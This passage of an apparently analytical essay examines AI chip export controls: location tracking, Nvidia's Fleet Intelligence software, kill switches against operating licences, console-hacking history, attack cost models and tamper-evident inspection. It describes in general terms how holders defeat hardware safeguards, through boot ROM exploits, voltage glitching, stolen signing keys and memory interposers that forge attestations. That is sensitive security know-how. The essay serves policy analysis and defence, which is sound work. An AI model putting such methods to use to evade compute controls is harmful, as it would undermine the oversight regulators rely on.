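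The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Reporting a chip's location is also much easier than preventing its holder from falsifying that location.

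In September, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that location checks would probably be affordable and produce leads for investigators, but that their serious shortcomings had received too little attention. It favored timed replies, backed by inspections when a reply looked suspicious. It recommended that a certified third party run the landmarks, since a chip company has an interest in its customers passing the checks.

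### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence software is free, and that it also monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement. That is a small number, since a single leading developer typically used more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

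Fleet Intelligence gives an honest customer a convenient way to prove that its chips are where they should be. Nvidia has not explained how well it would work against a dishonest customer. Newsroom America reports that the company would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Even so, investigators have a reason to visit if a chip stops reporting.

### The case against kill switches

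Nvidia objected to stronger controls in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned it over alleged backdoors in chips sold there. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US plan for encrypted telephones with built-in access for the authorities. He did not object to functions such as wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

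Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not involve kill switches. A campaign page called *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids them, but the wording it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. The basic requirement is to detect diverted chips, and a location check doesn't need the power to disable a chip.

Reber's argument has more force against the stricter bill Foster plans for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. Aarne and colleagues at CNAS argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that operating licences need no secret monitoring or backdoor. That is true of the design, but a regulator could still stop the chips by not renewing their licences.

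A licence is nevertheless safer than a command that switches chips off, because whoever stole the key for such a command could shut down other people's computers. A thief with the regulator's licensing key could run his own chips indefinitely, but everyone else's chips would keep accepting genuine licences. The danger to honest users comes from the regulator, which might refuse a renewal for political reasons or have a system failure. A hospital that depended on the chips would then lose the use of them. Foreign buyers have good reason to worry about this, even if they oppose smuggling.

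### Why the record should worry regulators

The holder of an AI chip can experiment on it as freely as a console owner can on a console. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that a holder with physical access might circumvent mechanisms that enforce rules in the chip. O'Gara and colleagues agree that such mechanisms must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states.

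Such opponents have far more to gain than someone who wants free games. Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than about $600. At $30,000 each, 10,000 AI chips are worth $300 million, and a state may value the resulting AI far more than the hardware. Compared with those sums, Plin's $250,000 laser equipment would be a minor expense.

An error in the silicon would also last as long as the chips. Even if an update could limit the damage, a company or state evading a rule would refuse it, as Switch owners could. Hackers usually announce that they have broken a console because they want credit or customers, but an evader would have every reason to keep its method secret, so a regulator might go on trusting false reports for years.

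Nvidia has already tried to enforce a usage rule in its graphics chips. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said owners could not remove the limit because the chip, its firmware and its driver checked one another. The next month it accidentally published a development driver without the limit. Miners found other ways to recover part of the speed on later cards, and by May 2022 they had software that restored all of it.

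In February 2022 hackers also broke into Nvidia's network. They demanded that the company remove the limiter and leaked two of its software-signing certificates, which other criminals then used to sign malware. These were not the keys that protect the chips' firmware, but a regulator's licensing key could also be stolen, and no chip could prevent that. The thief could then write valid licences without touching the hardware, just as hackers who had Sony's private key could sign PlayStation 3 software.

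The memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026, which produced false attestations from current server processors, are more direct evidence about AI chips than any console hack. Anyone who relies on those processors to report on training runs would have to keep whoever has the hardware from physically reaching the memory.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A console maker has to protect tens of millions of machines in private homes. Advanced AI chips are much rarer. In 2023 they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, according to an estimate by Heim and Pilz that O'Gara and colleagues cite. Most are in large data centres, which are hard to hide. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s use 70 megawatts before cooling. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared sites by their heat, although power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

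An attacker also needs many chips to train a leading model. Suppose each H100 achieves 40% of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes:

| Unlocked chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

An attack that takes a week in a laboratory for each chip would be of little use for training, which takes thousands of chips. Petrie made this argument in 2024, writing that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. The argument is much weaker for running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips. It also does not cover software attacks that work on every chip of the same design, such as the Switch's boot ROM attack, which would have been as easy on the ten-thousandth console as on the second.

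Attackers' motives would also differ. Hobbyists broke many of the consoles, but they would have little reason to attack a location check on an AI chip, because the chip already runs whatever its owner writes. A licence that restricted ordinary users might give them a reason.

Many chip holders would want the mechanism to work. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a lot to lose if Nvidia catches it cheating. Console makers had a similar hold over owners who wanted new games and online play.

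Chip companies also replace their AI chips every year or two, so they can correct a silicon error while most of their sales are still ahead. They would not have to win over a whole industry first, as Microsoft had to with Palladium, because Nvidia designs most of the chips and a government can make the mechanisms compulsory. RAND researchers have also suggested an incentive, allowing exports of otherwise restricted chips if they contain such mechanisms.

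These differences help most with companies that have a business to protect and let inspectors in. They help much less with a state that has smuggled chips into a military site, because it does not expect to buy more from Nvidia openly and no inspectors will visit. Enforcement then depends entirely on the chip's own security, and the console record is a fair, if anything optimistic, guide to how well that security will hold up.

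### What a break would cost per chip

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose it costs $5 million to develop an attack and $500 in labour and parts to apply it to each chip. If *n* is the number of chips and *m* the number of times the holder must repeat the work on each, the cost per chip is

$5,000,000 / *n* + $500 · *m*

For 10,000 chips and a single break, this is $500 + $500 = $1,000, or about 3% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

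| Case | Research per chip | Other cost per chip | Total | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, broken once | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | 3% |
| 100 chips, broken once | $50,000 | $500 | $50,500 | 168% |
| 10,000 chips, work repeated monthly for a year | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 | 22% |
| 10,000 chips, work and research repeated monthly for a year | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 working chips, with one in five ruined | $500 | $8,125 | $8,625 | 29% |

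In the last case, the attacker has to start with 12,500 chips and ruins 2,500 of them. Those ruined chips cost $75 million, far more than the research, so a chip that destroys its keys when it detects an attack could raise the attacker's costs more than one that is harder to break into.

With these figures, an attack costs more per chip than the chip is worth if the holder has fewer than about 170 chips. That limit is useful only if the holder could buy unrestricted chips instead. A state under an embargo can't, so it might pay $50,500 to free a $30,000 chip. It might also get the research from an ally or find it on the internet, where the DDRop designs are available.

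Monthly licences make evasion harder only if the holder must repeat the attack, such as glitching the chip, at every renewal. A holder who has taken over the boot ROM can remove the licence check permanently, and one who has the regulator's signing key can issue unlimited licences. Short licences are more useful against a smuggler who has not broken any of these protections. His chips stop working at the end of the month because the regulator does not renew licences for missing chips.

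### Revealing tampering instead of preventing it

A tamper-resistant chip keeps attackers out, while a tamper-evident one shows afterwards that they got in. Ansari argues that chips used to check compliance with a treaty need only be tamper-evident, like the equipment of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's seals and cameras can't stop a state from removing nuclear material, but they can make it likely that inspectors will notice.

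Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a holder has tampered with a fraction *f* of the chips and an inspector examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose the holder has altered 500 chips in a data centre of 10,000, so the altered fraction *f* is 0.05. An inspector who examines 59 chips has a 95% chance of catching him. If he has altered only 100, the inspector must examine 299 for the same chance. Tampering with fewer chips is harder to detect, but it gains him less computing.

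The calculation assumes that the holder doesn't choose the sample or know when the inspector is coming. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for mentioning "periodic" audits, because a company with advance notice could move incriminating equipment out. The inspector must also be able to recognise tampering. That is easy if someone has cut open a sealed case, but a software attack may leave no marks, and a holder can unplug a memory interposer before the visit.

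Attestation can't fill this gap by itself, because anyone with the chip's key can forge its reports. Physical seals and attestation are more useful together, because defeating one does not automatically defeat the other.

The Chip Security Act already contains a modest form of tamper evidence. A reporting rule under it would cover chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that they are still where they belong, and any evidence of attempted tampering. These reports would help investigators even if smugglers could defeat the mechanism on every chip, as long as most smugglers made mistakes or didn't try. The reports would not stop a state from using chips it had already diverted.

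### AI as attacker and verifier

AI has made it much easier to work out how a program functions without its source code. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. One of their main websites, decomp.dev, announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. A chip's firmware is also a finished program, and anyone who gets a readable copy can study it in private. An AI agent had already helped one researcher take control of the Switch 2 in about two weeks.

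Defenders can use the same skill to prove that code is correct. In October 2026, Anthropic described using its AI model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, to write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A computer can check every step of such a proof. Before AI could write these proofs, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

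Boot ROMs are good candidates for proofs because they are small, and nobody can correct them later. Proofs would have prevented some of the failures in consoles and servers but not others:

| Failure | Would a proof about the code have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Switch boot ROM copied too much data | yes, this is a memory error |
| PlayStation 3 loader overwrote itself with a revocation list | yes, for the same reason |
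| First Xbox tested only four bytes of its loader | only if the designers had asked for proof that it would detect any change |
| Revised Xbox used a weak hash | no, the fault was in the choice of cipher |
| Sony repeated its signing nonces | not in the console's code, only in Sony's signing software |
| Voltage glitches on the Xbox One and a laser on the RP2350 | no, the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly |
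| Interposers on server memory | no, the processor's encryption did what Intel and AMD had designed it to do |

Proofs could therefore prevent many of the cheap attacks, including those that spread as a free program. An attacker would more often have to work on each chip's hardware, and in that case a large number of chips favours the regulator. AI can also help with physical attacks, for instance by analysing measurements, but someone still has to open the servers.

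Timing favours the attacker, because a designer can check a boot ROM only with the AI models available before manufacture, while whoever holds the chip can use each new model for as long as the chip is in service. If the designer has proved that the ROM has the right property, a better model can't find a counterexample, but it can still look for weaknesses the proof doesn't cover, and the designer can fix those only in the next chip.
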